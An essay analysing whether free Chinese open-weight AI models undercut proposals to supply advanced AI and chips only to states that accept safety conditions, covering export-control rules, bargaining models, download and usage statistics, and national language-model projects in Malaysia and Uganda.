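# Chinese open-weight AI models as an alternative to safety-conditioned access

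## Conditional access to AI and why an alternative weakens it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to a request. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. American companies such as Meta pioneered the practice and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on what states can do when they depend on foreign AI.

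Some researchers and officials have proposed that the states that make the most advanced AI models, and the chips used to train and run them, should supply other states only if those states accept safety or security rules. This works best when the other states have no alternative, but Chinese open-weight models give them one. A government that can download a capable model for free loses less by refusing the rules, so the supplier can ask less of it. How much less is an empirical question that depends partly on who controls the chips.

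### Open-weight and closed models

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses. Customers send requests and get answers, but they never hold the weights. The developer can therefore turn a customer away or end the service, and its government can, in effect, do the same. In June 2026, for example, a US licensing order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide.

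Nobody can withdraw an open model that users have already downloaded. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines an open model as one that users can inspect, modify and run as they like. Modifying usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, for instance in a local language. The original model is called the base model, and the adapted version is a derivative. Abilities can also pass from closed models to open ones through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another without using its weights.

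Safety rules are hard to attach to open weights because the publisher cannot see what users do with them or stop a user from training the safeguards away. This makes testing before release more important, but developers do little of the kind that would help. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all of the practices, and most met none. A state that turns down conditional access and builds on open weights will usually be using a model that nobody has tested with open release in mind.

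Even when the weights are free, running a model to answer requests (inference) takes chips and data centres (compute), though far less than training a new model. Nearly every state is unable to train models at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given date. According to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the cost of frontier training grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. For most governments, the realistic alternative to an American closed model is therefore to run someone else's published weights on whatever chips they can get.

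### Two designs for conditional access

Under safety-conditioned access, a supplier provides models, chips or cloud services only to states or firms that accept safety or security requirements. This arrangement can take the form of a club, a group of states that share a benefit and withhold it from states that do not accept the group's rules.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes one such club in detail. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole states, leaving each state to police its own companies. To be certified, a state would have to license the firms that train large models, the individual models, and the data centres that supply the computing power. The report's illustrative thresholds are 10^24 training operations for a model and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. Operators of licensed data centres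 could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms, and they would have to report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes.

Certified states would enforce the scheme through trade by refusing imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips, models and AI products to those states. Aviation already works in a similar way. If a country's regulators fall short of international safety standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

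Trager and colleagues suggest an optional clause to make the club harder to undermine from within: a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement takes political effort, and each member would rather leave the job to the others. Under the clause, punishment would happen by default, and the effort would fall on whoever wanted to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one of a few key markets left, others might follow until the strong version of the agreement collapsed into a weaker one.

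The scheme also gives states incentives to join. The organization would monitor companies for states that lack the staff to do it, and it or a sister body would share safe AI technology with members. Low compliance costs make joining easier for poor countries, which matters once they can get AI elsewhere.

Trager and colleagues noted that using a model takes far less computing power than building one, so many states could use even the most advanced systems once they had the weights. They also pointed to the "no undercut" policy of existing export-control groups, which stops a buyer refused by one member from going to another. That policy binds only members, so unless China joins, a Chinese company can undercut the group by publishing a strong model for free. Trager and colleagues thought the great powers might share an interest in preventing this, since none of them wants smaller actors to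 be able to use open models to threaten it.

The US government came closer to putting conditional access into practice. On 13 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). According to the agency's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), buyers willing to accept safety and security measures would get American models and large clusters of chips.

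The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Listed close allies could receive advanced chips without a licence. For countries under a US arms embargo, officials would presume against granting licences, whatever the quantity. Every other country had a cap. Officials would presume in favour of licences until the country's total reached the cap, and refuse them afterwards. Small orders were exempt from the cap.

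A company could avoid the national cap by winning approval for its data centres, which required meeting security conditions. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists checks on ownership, personnel and supply chains, security measures specific to AI, and compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. Companies from the United States and allied countries could seek a single approval to build almost anywhere, but they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in those countries and could place no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

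The rule also covered cloud services. A company that received chips through the allies' exemption had to certify that it would not, without permission, rent them out to train controlled models for firms based outside the allied list (BIS, 2025). Otherwise, a firm in a capped country could have trained its model on chips rented from an exempt company.

For models themselves, BIS required a licence to send the weights of a closed model to a broad set of countries if its training had used more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the figure in the certification scheme. These would have been the first export controls on AI model weights in US law, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe. BIS exempted all open-weight models, as well as any closed model, however large, that was less powerful than the best open-weight model.

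BIS included that last exemption because withholding a model achieves little if the buyer can download a better one. The control therefore covered only closed models more capable than the best open ones. That threshold would have moved with every strong open release from any country, so a Chinese laboratory could have freed American closed models from control by publishing a better open model.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it, arguing that it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. According to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), officials were told not to enforce the rule, but the formal notice of rescission and a replacement had not yet been issued.

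No club of states yet shares advanced AI in return for safety commitments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that many existing initiatives rested on voluntary commitments or broad principles, while stricter ideas remained proposals. Those proposals differed widely, with training thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The events of 2025 and 2026 can test the bargaining argument only in part, because none of them shows a government considering a safety treaty. They include states under sanctions, a state that accepted commercial and political terms, and a supplier that cut off its own customers.

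### Why a club needs to exclude

Economists worked out the logic of such clubs for climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, so each country does best when others make the cuts, a problem known as free-riding. In the simplest model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), ten countries of equal size that act alone settle on a carbon price a tenth of the efficient level. Letting them form groups barely helps. As a group grows, its agreed price rises further above what any member would choose alone, so leaving becomes more tempting. Only groups of two or three are stable, and pairs raise the average price to just a fifth of the efficient level.

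Nordhaus's remedy was to penalise outsiders with a uniform tariff on everything they sell to members. He calculated that a fairly low tariff would draw in most countries as long as the target carbon price was $50 a ton or less. He also set out four conditions for any successful club: there is something worth sharing, each member gains from belonging even after paying its dues, members can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves, and no member wants to leave.

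AI safety has the same structure, at least in part, because a state that regulates its developers bears the burden of precautions that protect everyone. But open weights weaken the condition that a club can exclude outsiders. An American supplier can still refuse to serve a country, but that country loses only the advantage of the closed model over the best free one. A club that cannot keep models from outsiders may still be able to withhold chips, which are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. Advocates of training thresholds, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

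Nordhaus's tariff is also harder to escape than a refusal to supply AI. It falls on unrelated goods, so an outsider cannot avoid it by finding a substitute for the thing the club was set up to govern. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose has a similar advantage, since a free Chinese model would not reopen a closed export market. Using one might even close a market, because their scheme would have members require that any AI used in developing a product was trained in a certified state, and China might not be one. That requirement would be hard to enforce, however, because customs officers cannot easily tell which model was used to design a product.

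### The most a club can ask

A little algebra makes the effect of an alternative precise. Let F be the value to a state of the club's models, and K the value of the chips and cloud services that come only with membership. Let O be the value of the state's outside option, meaning the best result it can get if it walks away. If the conditions of membership cost the state C, joining leaves it with F + K − C and refusing leaves it with O. It joins only if

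C ≤ F + K − O.

The right-hand side is the upper limit on the club's total demands. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and only illustrate how that limit changes.

| Situation | F | K | O | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 100 | 40 | 0 | 140 |
| A good free model and enough chips to run it | 100 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| The same free model, but too few chips | 100 | 40 | 45 | 95 |
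| Too few chips, and fear that the club may cut members off | 80 | 40 | 45 | 75 |

A free model worth 70 halves the ceiling. A shortage of chips restores part of it, because a model that a state cannot run at scale is worth less. Fear of a cut-off, which the supplier itself has caused, then lowers the ceiling by 20, because a government will discount a service that could be withdrawn suddenly.

Control of chips adds to the club's bargaining power in two ways, because access to them rewards members and lack of access makes the alternative worse for everyone else. If anyone could buy chips freely, membership would offer no advantage in getting them, so K would be 0, and O would go back up to 70. The ceiling would then be 30 instead of 95. Control of chips therefore supplies 65 of the club's 95 units of bargaining power in this example, although K is only 40. Real proportions could be quite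 different, but the double effect holds wherever the club's members also control the hardware that free models need.

C includes both safety demands, such as audits and secure storage of weights, and demands that serve the supplier's strategic position. The Diffusion Framework had both kinds. Its data-centre security standards protected chips and weights from theft. Its quotas on where companies could put their chips served to keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries, an aim that Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, stated in BIS's announcement. If the ceiling is 95 and political demands take up 60, 35 is left for safety. If the ceiling drops to 75 and the political demands stay the same, only 15 is left. A better free model lowers the ceiling, and a supplier that protects its political aims first will cut its safety demands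 before anything else.

The ceiling is the most that a state will bear, and a negotiated deal may fall well short of it. Economists were confused about how an outside option affects the deal until *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared two predictions. The results favoured the prediction, based on an analysis of how strategic bargainers would behave, that an outside option makes no difference unless the bargainer would actually take it. On this view, a threat to leave for something worse than the deal on the table is empty. The older approach treated the outside option as what a party receives while there is no agreement and split whatever remained, so any improvement in a party's alternative would improve its deal.

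An invented example shows how far the two views can differ. Suppose F + K = 140, each unit the state gives up is worth one unit to the club, and both sides are equally patient. With no alternative, they split the 140 evenly, so the state accepts conditions that require it to give up 70. If the state has an alternative worth 45, the older method gives it that 45 plus half of the remaining 95, so it gives up only 47.5. On the strategic view, the state still gives up 70, because the 70 it keeps is more than the 45 it could get elsewhere. The conditions ease only if the alternative is worth more than 70. If it is worth 90, the state must keep at least 90, so it gives up 50.

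When a government can negotiate terms, a modest improvement in a mediocre free model may take it from having no effect on the negotiation to having a large one. A published rule such as the Diffusion Framework is closer to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so whether a government accepts depends directly on the ceiling.

Later theory makes the threshold less firm. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea studied a seller who can deal with either of two buyers, one of whom values the good more highly. The principle predicts a price equal to the greater of half the higher valuation and the full lower valuation. They found that one standard way of solving the game supports this prediction, but a more permissive one allows any price from half the higher valuation up to all of it, as well as costly delay and a sale to the buyer who values the good less. A state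 courted by two suppliers is in a position similar to the seller's, and it might do better than the principle predicts.

The ceiling also tends to fall over time. Once someone has demonstrated a frontier capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), Sytsma of the research organisation RAND included this decline in a model of regimes that try to keep dangerous capabilities from untrustworthy actors, and concluded that export controls and cloud rules work only for a limited time. In the terms used here, O keeps rising for any fixed level of ability, and the ceiling holds only if F rises with it. Sytsma would use that time to build safeguards further downstream, at the scarce inputs needed to turn an AI capability into a harm. If that is right, the conditions a state accepts today are worth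 most when they create something that will outlast the supplier's lead, such as a working regulator.

### Excluded and reluctant states

The formula describes a choice that excluded states, those that providers of advanced AI refuse to supply, do not have. Countries under arms embargo were in this position under the Diffusion Framework, since they could not ordinarily have obtained a licence by meeting any data-centre standard. For excluded states, F + K − O measures the harm caused by the refusal, and a better free model reduces that harm. F + K − O becomes a ceiling on the suppliers' demands only if they make an offer, such as lifting the embargo in return for a change of policy.

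A reluctant state could have access but does not want to accept the conditions. Most countries in the capped middle tier were potentially reluctant states, and nearly every outsider would be one under the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, because any state that met the standards could join. Reluctant states are the real test of a safety club, because when an excluded state adopts Chinese weights, it shows that it needed a model but little about what conditions it would have accepted to get a different one.

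To estimate the ceiling for a real country, we need to know how well the free models do the work it wants done, in its own languages, compared with the closed models it could otherwise use. We also need to know whether it has the chips, the electricity, and the engineers to fine-tune a base model and keep a service running. The reliability of each supplier is harder to judge. An American company can lose permission to serve a country within days. A Chinese developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones, and a state that has built on an old model will fall further behind with each release it misses.

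## How widely Chinese open-weight models are used

Developers now download more open-weight models from Chinese companies than from American ones. This is good evidence that the models are useful, but weaker evidence that they give governments bargaining power. A government gains an outside option only if it can use a model for its own purposes, and the usual measures count downloads, adapted models or amounts of text regardless of who the user is.

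### Downloads

Developers publish and download most open models through Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million of them. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had received 41 per cent of downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. *China is winning the open source AI race*, daily.dev's summary of the report, puts the American share at 36.5 per cent between February 2025 and February 2026.

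Other researchers counted a narrower set of models and found a wider gap. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used weekly download histories from June 2020 to August 2025. Among popular new models, Chinese ones took 44.2 per cent of downloads and American ones 27.9 per cent, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and other specialised tools. By its count, China overtook the United States in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million, which gives China 56 per cent of the total for those three regions.

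All of these figures depend on what counts as a download. As Lambert and Brand explain, Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including requests from software. A company's automated tests may fetch the same small model every time a programmer changes some code, while an organisation that copies a model to its own servers and runs it for years may count only once. A ministry that ran a model on its own servers, as the bargaining argument requires, would therefore barely show up in these figures.

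Automatic requests are disproportionately for small models. Among models with a declared size, those with fewer than a billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1 per cent. Both figures come from a second Hugging Face report, published on 14 August 2026, as cited by theCUBE Research.

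One small model shows how much this can distort the totals. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them, but it cannot answer questions. Users and their programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months, according to news.baeke.info (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the August report. That is about three quarters of the downloads Hugging Face recorded for Alibaba's entire Qwen family, the most popular Chinese models, over the first seven months of 2026.

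Lambert and Brand exclude search models of this kind, but models under 10 billion parameters still make up about three quarters of the downloads they track. The ranking changes among larger models, which matter more to a state that wants something close to the frontier. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, has 47 per cent of tracked downloads of models above 250 billion parameters. An American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, leads between 100 and 250 billion. It had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, more than any of the bigger Chinese models. American companies therefore supply part of the free alternative, so some of it would remain if Chinese companies stopped publishing.

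### Alibaba's 3 billion

In August 2026, Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that the models had reached this figure in the past six months. eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) described the figure as a cumulative total across all platforms.

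Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own site from January to July 2026, or roughly 290 million a month. At that rate, six months of downloads would total about 1.75 billion. For Alibaba's claim to be true over six months, other platforms, such as China's ModelScope, would have had to account for another 1.25 billion.

The cumulative reading fits better. Lambert and Brand count 942 million Qwen downloads by March 2026, including 154 million in February alone, so the family probably had fewer than 800 million by the end of 2025. Adding Hugging Face's count for 2026 gives a little over 2.8 billion at most, which leaves a few hundred million for other sites. The sum is rough because the two counts do not cover exactly the same Qwen models. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen's 2026 downloads were almost five times Google's 418 million and nine times Meta's 227 million.

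### Adapted models

Derivatives are better evidence of use than downloads, because someone has to make each one. According to the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and Google's models had 82,506. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year.

Alibaba reports more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, a figure that CCPIT cites alongside Hugging Face's count. Alibaba may be including models on other platforms, and the total also depends on how a derivative is defined. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 models with a Qwen tag.

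Making a derivative can take months of training or a few minutes of file conversion. The third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning. Lambert and Brand tried to remove the most trivial cases by excluding copies reformatted to run on personal computers and any derivative with five or fewer downloads. Chinese models were the base for 10 per cent of the remaining new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026.

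Qwen accounted for 69 per cent in February, so nearly all of China's lead on this measure depends on one company continuing to publish its models. Most Chinese models have permissive licences. Of 178 Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face tracked in 2026, 59 per cent used the Apache 2.0 licence and 22 per cent the MIT licence, both of which allow commercial use and modification. But eWeek noted that some recent large releases have tighter terms.

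A study of 1,845 South Korean models found that 49.3 per cent had a Chinese base, even though South Korea has no trouble getting American AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that the country has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other except the United States, and that its use of DeepSeek is minimal. So South Korean developers often build on Chinese weights, while the public mostly uses an American closed model.

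Hugging Face described in March how the South Korean government has named five domestic companies and research groups to produce competitive models. The government evidently does not think a good supply of foreign weights is enough.

### Use through hosted services

Many people use open models without downloading them, by sending requests to a company that runs the model. Closed models are available only this way, so they never appear in download counts. China's 41 per cent is a share of the market for downloadable models, which excludes the best-known products of OpenAI and Anthropic.

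OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. It measures traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Lambert and Brand obtained its monthly figures for the ten most-used open models and found that Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026.

More recent weekly rankings also include closed models. In the week ending 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion tokens, nearly six times the 19 trillion handled by the three American models. Models outside the top nine handled the other 80 trillion, so Chinese models had at least about 53 per cent of all traffic.

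The figures also vary widely from week to week. For the following week, an automatically generated market note, 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算* (2026), put usage of the ranked Chinese models at 166 trillion tokens, up 49 per cent. Most of the increase came from one DeepSeek model, which rose from 65 trillion to 100 trillion.

OpenRouter's figures cover only traffic that passes through it, so they omit requests sent directly to a model's developer and usage through cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps (Liu 2026, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, in Chinese). Its customers may also be unusually sensitive to price, since a marketplace makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. The ranking groups models by country, regardless of whether their weights are published.

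Liu reported that foreign models still lead clearly on OpenRouter when use is measured by spending rather than tokens, with Anthropic's Claude models first in most categories of work. For writing code, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 per cent of spending, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1 per cent, and the DeepSeek model that led the token ranking 5.2 per cent. The customers who paid for Claude could easily have switched to a cheaper Chinese model, so the best closed model was still worth a good deal more to them for that work. A government with similar needs would give something up by refusing access to it.

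### DeepSeek's users by country

The measures so far don't show where the users are, but Microsoft has tried to estimate this from data that Windows computers send it. In the latest edition of its survey, published on 21 September 2026, Microsoft estimated that 18.8 per cent of working-age people worldwide and 16.2 per cent in the Global South use AI, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026). The country estimates for DeepSeek below come from the January edition and cover the second half of 2025.

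| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share of the AI market |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |
| Ethiopia | 11–14%, or 18% |
| Zimbabwe | 11–14%, or 17% |
| Uganda and Niger | 11–14% |

The top four figures come from Microsoft's own text. Those for Iran and Syria, and the range for the African countries, come from an Associated Press story carried by Republic World (2026). The higher figures for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe come from the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026), and neither account explains the difference. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

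Outside China, DeepSeek does best where American services face restrictions. In Africa, price and distribution probably matter more. Microsoft pointed to DeepSeek's free chatbot, which requires no credit card, and to promotion by Huawei and other Chinese companies through partnerships and telecom services. The Associated Press reported that in many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was also the default chatbot on phones from companies such as Huawei.

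Those phones are a problem for the estimates. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) explains that Microsoft starts with more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for everything else. In a country where most people go online by phone, the estimate depends heavily on that adjustment, which has to account for the phones on which DeepSeek may come preinstalled.

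A large share of a small market can also be very few people. In late 2025, an average of 14 per cent of working-age people in the Global South used AI. If a country matched that average and 14 per cent of its AI users chose DeepSeek, about 2 per cent of its working-age people would use DeepSeek.

More importantly for the bargaining argument, people who use DeepSeek's chatbot send their questions to servers that DeepSeek controls, so the company could cut them off just as the supplier of a closed model could. A country where half of AI users rely on the chatbot has a useful second foreign supplier, but it lacks the independence that comes from running a model domestically, which DeepSeek's published weights would allow it to try.

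### From developers to governments

Showing that a government has an alternative would require evidence that a particular system does a particular job. The most direct evidence would be a public service that runs on weights the state holds and on machines no foreign supplier can switch off. Officials could test this by cutting the system's connections to foreign servers for a week and seeing whether the work continued. National language models, such as those in Malaysia, Singapore and Uganda, come closer to such evidence than any download count.

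South Korea's experience suggests how much a model's command of the local language matters for adoption. On a benchmark drawn from the national university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft names this improvement as one cause of the country's surge in AI use. Whether a model is a real alternative also depends on the task. A small model that sorts tax forms reliably is a real alternative for that job, but it would do little to help the government refuse conditions on a model it wanted for scientific research or cyber defence.

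Maintaining the service takes people and infrastructure. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) found that 88.9 per cent of people in the Global South have electricity, 65.7 per cent have internet access and 48.2 per cent have basic digital skills. In the Global North, the figures are 98.1, 90.1 and 70.1 per cent. A government could run a model in a well-equipped capital despite these gaps, but it would struggle to deliver the service to everyone who needed it. It would also need engineers to evaluate new models. According to Hugging Face, developers' engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, which is far less than a ministry usually takes to buy software.

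Even a working system would show only that the government could refuse a supplier's conditions, and officials might still prefer to accept them. Evidence of bargaining power would have to come from the negotiations, either from a condition that the government rejected or from one that the supplier dropped because it believed the government would otherwise refuse the deal. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) observed that China, India and the Gulf states are all expanding what they offer to governments in the Global South, so Chinese weights might not be the only source of that power. The best comparison would be of two similar countries negotiating with the same supplier when only one of them already had a substitute running.

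## National language models in Malaysia, Singapore and Uganda

Malaysia, Singapore and Uganda can all get American AI, yet each has a prominent project that uses Chinese model weights. Because people in each place had several suppliers available, their choices are evidence of the Chinese models' quality, but not of which safety conditions these states would accept.

### Malaysia's announcement and retraction

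On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that her country would be the first to run AI servers with Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale. Her prepared remarks, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025), promised 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026 and a model from DeepSeek. According to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*, Teo described the far smaller system she launched that day as a cloud service that a Malaysian company, Skyvast, would run on eight Ascend chips and that would offer DeepSeek's open model.

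The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, shared reports of the speech and cited them as a reason to repeal the Diffusion Framework (Fortune, 2025). He presumably meant that a country short of American chips will buy Chinese ones. But the Commerce Department had announced the repeal six days before Teo spoke, so her plan cannot have caused it.

Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei within a day and gave no reason. The trade ministry then denied any government involvement in the project and promised to respect all applicable export controls, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). A Huawei spokesman said the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, Malay Mail (2025) reported. His denial covers only sales, which leaves open whether Skyvast had eight chips from another source.

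The visible American pressure consisted of Sacks's comments and a recent Commerce Department warning about Chinese AI chips. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, an article on why countries adopt Chinese models, treats the retraction as a display of Washington's leverage. Confusion inside the Malaysian government may also have contributed. The trade ministry had not reviewed the project, and Lee Chee Leong of the University of Malaya told The Wire China that Malaysian departments sometimes conflict over policy partly because they fail to communicate. Still, a ministry would have had little reason to mention export controls if it only wanted to correct a colleague. Malaysia's fast-growing data-centre industry needs American chips, and in May 2025 it was unclear what rules would replace the Diffusion Framework.

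Malaysian officials disowned a plan to use Huawei's chips but soon publicly endorsed a chatbot that uses a DeepSeek model. In August 2025, the deputy prime minister launched NurAI, which the Malaysian blockchain company Zetrix promotes as a collaboration with DeepSeek and as the first AI to follow Islamic law. Zetrix hopes to sell it to government agencies. The Wire China also reported that the Chinese province of Guangxi invested 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in an AI centre in Kuala Lumpur, with Zetrix as its local partner.

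### What Malaysia built afterwards

The most visible Malaysian models now come from YTL AI Labs, part of a utilities and infrastructure conglomerate that has worked with Nvidia since 2023. Its chief executive, Foong Chee Mun, told The Wire China that the company trained its Ilmu models on the largest cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips outside America. He also credited Chinese laboratories' published research. The article describes Ilmu as YTL's own model family and names no base model, so the Chinese contribution may be more in methods than in weights.

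YTL sells Ilmu directly to the public. In June 2026 it began offering the ILMUchat assistant through the group's mobile operator, Yes (The Star, *YTL AI Labs powers Yes to become Malaysia’s AI-first telco*, 2026). In August, Malaysians aged 18 to 30 could claim three free months of the paid version, worth RM150 (SoyaCincau, *AI Untuk Rakyat*, 2026). A coding tool followed in October. YTL also worked with Nvidia on an open dataset of 1.35 million fictional Malaysians who reflect the country's population, which Aisyah described in September in *YTL AI Labs lancar dataset 1.35 juta persona sintetik Malaysia* (2026). YTL has made Ilmu easy to try, but free subscriptions are poor evidence that people prefer it to ChatGPT.

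Foong worries that the creators of closed AI systems will always control them, and he said open models appeal to governments because they are "something that you can control". His worry now applies to some Chinese companies too, since Alibaba has kept its latest Qwen models closed. YTL is less exposed than a company that only adapts other people's weights, because it has the chips to train its own models, but those chips are American.

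The government's own project is a sovereign AI cloud, meaning data centres under Malaysian control that would keep classified and personal data out of reach of foreign laws. Malaysia's 2026 budget set aside RM2 billion ($486 million) for the project. On 18 November 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump announced that the two countries would cooperate on it. According to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* (2026), the United States offered $50 million, and American companies may take part. Malaysia will decide how the system is designed, purchased and run, and will keep possession of the equipment and data.

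These are good terms for Malaysia, at least as its communications regulator described them. There is little evidence that the Chinese alternative helped secure them, although the United States had already seen Malaysia show interest in Huawei. Nothing in the reported terms indicates that Malaysia resisted a safety condition or that Washington dropped a demand, and American companies had their own reasons to want the business. The one time the United States showed its displeasure publicly, in a dispute over chips, Malaysia gave way within a day.

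### How Sunbird AI adapted Qwen to Ugandan languages

Uganda's project shows that a small team can build national language models with access only to an existing model's weights. People in Uganda speak about 40 languages, and most commercial AI products handle few of them. The Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI, which has partnered with the government since 2023, built two models called Sunflower from Alibaba's Qwen 3, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The top civil servant at Uganda's technology ministry unveiled them on 11 October 2025, according to *Uganda Launches AI Language Model That Beats ChatGPT at Local Languages* (Amonimo, 2025). The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, and IDRC, a Canadian government body that funds research in developing countries, funded the work.

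In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) describe how they began by collecting text, since much of what exists in Ugandan languages is not online. They scanned out-of-print books and school textbooks, gathered Bible translations in 28 languages, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station. For languages with very little text, they used a program to translate sentences from English. The result was about a billion characters, which they cut to 750 million by removing duplicates and clutter.

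Training then had three stages:

1. In continued pretraining, the model practises predicting the next token across all of this text, which is how Alibaba trained it in the first place. It picks up vocabulary, grammar and local facts. The team mixed in some ordinary conversations so that the model would not lose its existing ability to follow instructions.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers, mostly translations. The team used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, the version they chose would adjust 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million.
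3. In preference training, the model sees two answers to the same question, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. One pair taught it that the king of Buganda is the Kabaka. Others discouraged it from repeating the same word endlessly, a common fault in the earlier versions.

Volunteers who spoke the languages then looked for mistakes, and the team wrote new training examples to correct them. The models still did not understand slang, often mistranslated single words, and sometimes answered in a related language that was more common in their training data.

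To test translation, Akera and colleagues had professionals translate 100 everyday sentences into each of 31 languages. The scores below use chrF, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a translation overlaps with a human one in short strings of letters. The last column gives the percentage of multiple-choice general knowledge questions answered correctly in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili.

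| Model | Into English | From English | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower-32B | 0.435 | 0.357 | 41.7 |
| Sunflower-14B | 0.419 | 0.366 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.408 | 0.301 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.354 | 0.235 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.308 | 0.237 | – |

Qwen3-32B, without local training, averages 0.192 across both directions of translation, while Sunflower-32B, which has that training, averages 0.400. Sunflower beat every rival in 24 of the 31 languages. For translating a health leaflet into Acholi, for example, Uganda's free alternative was better than the closed models of the day. On general knowledge, it scored higher than Qwen's 28.2 per cent but much lower than GPT-4o, an American closed model from 2024.

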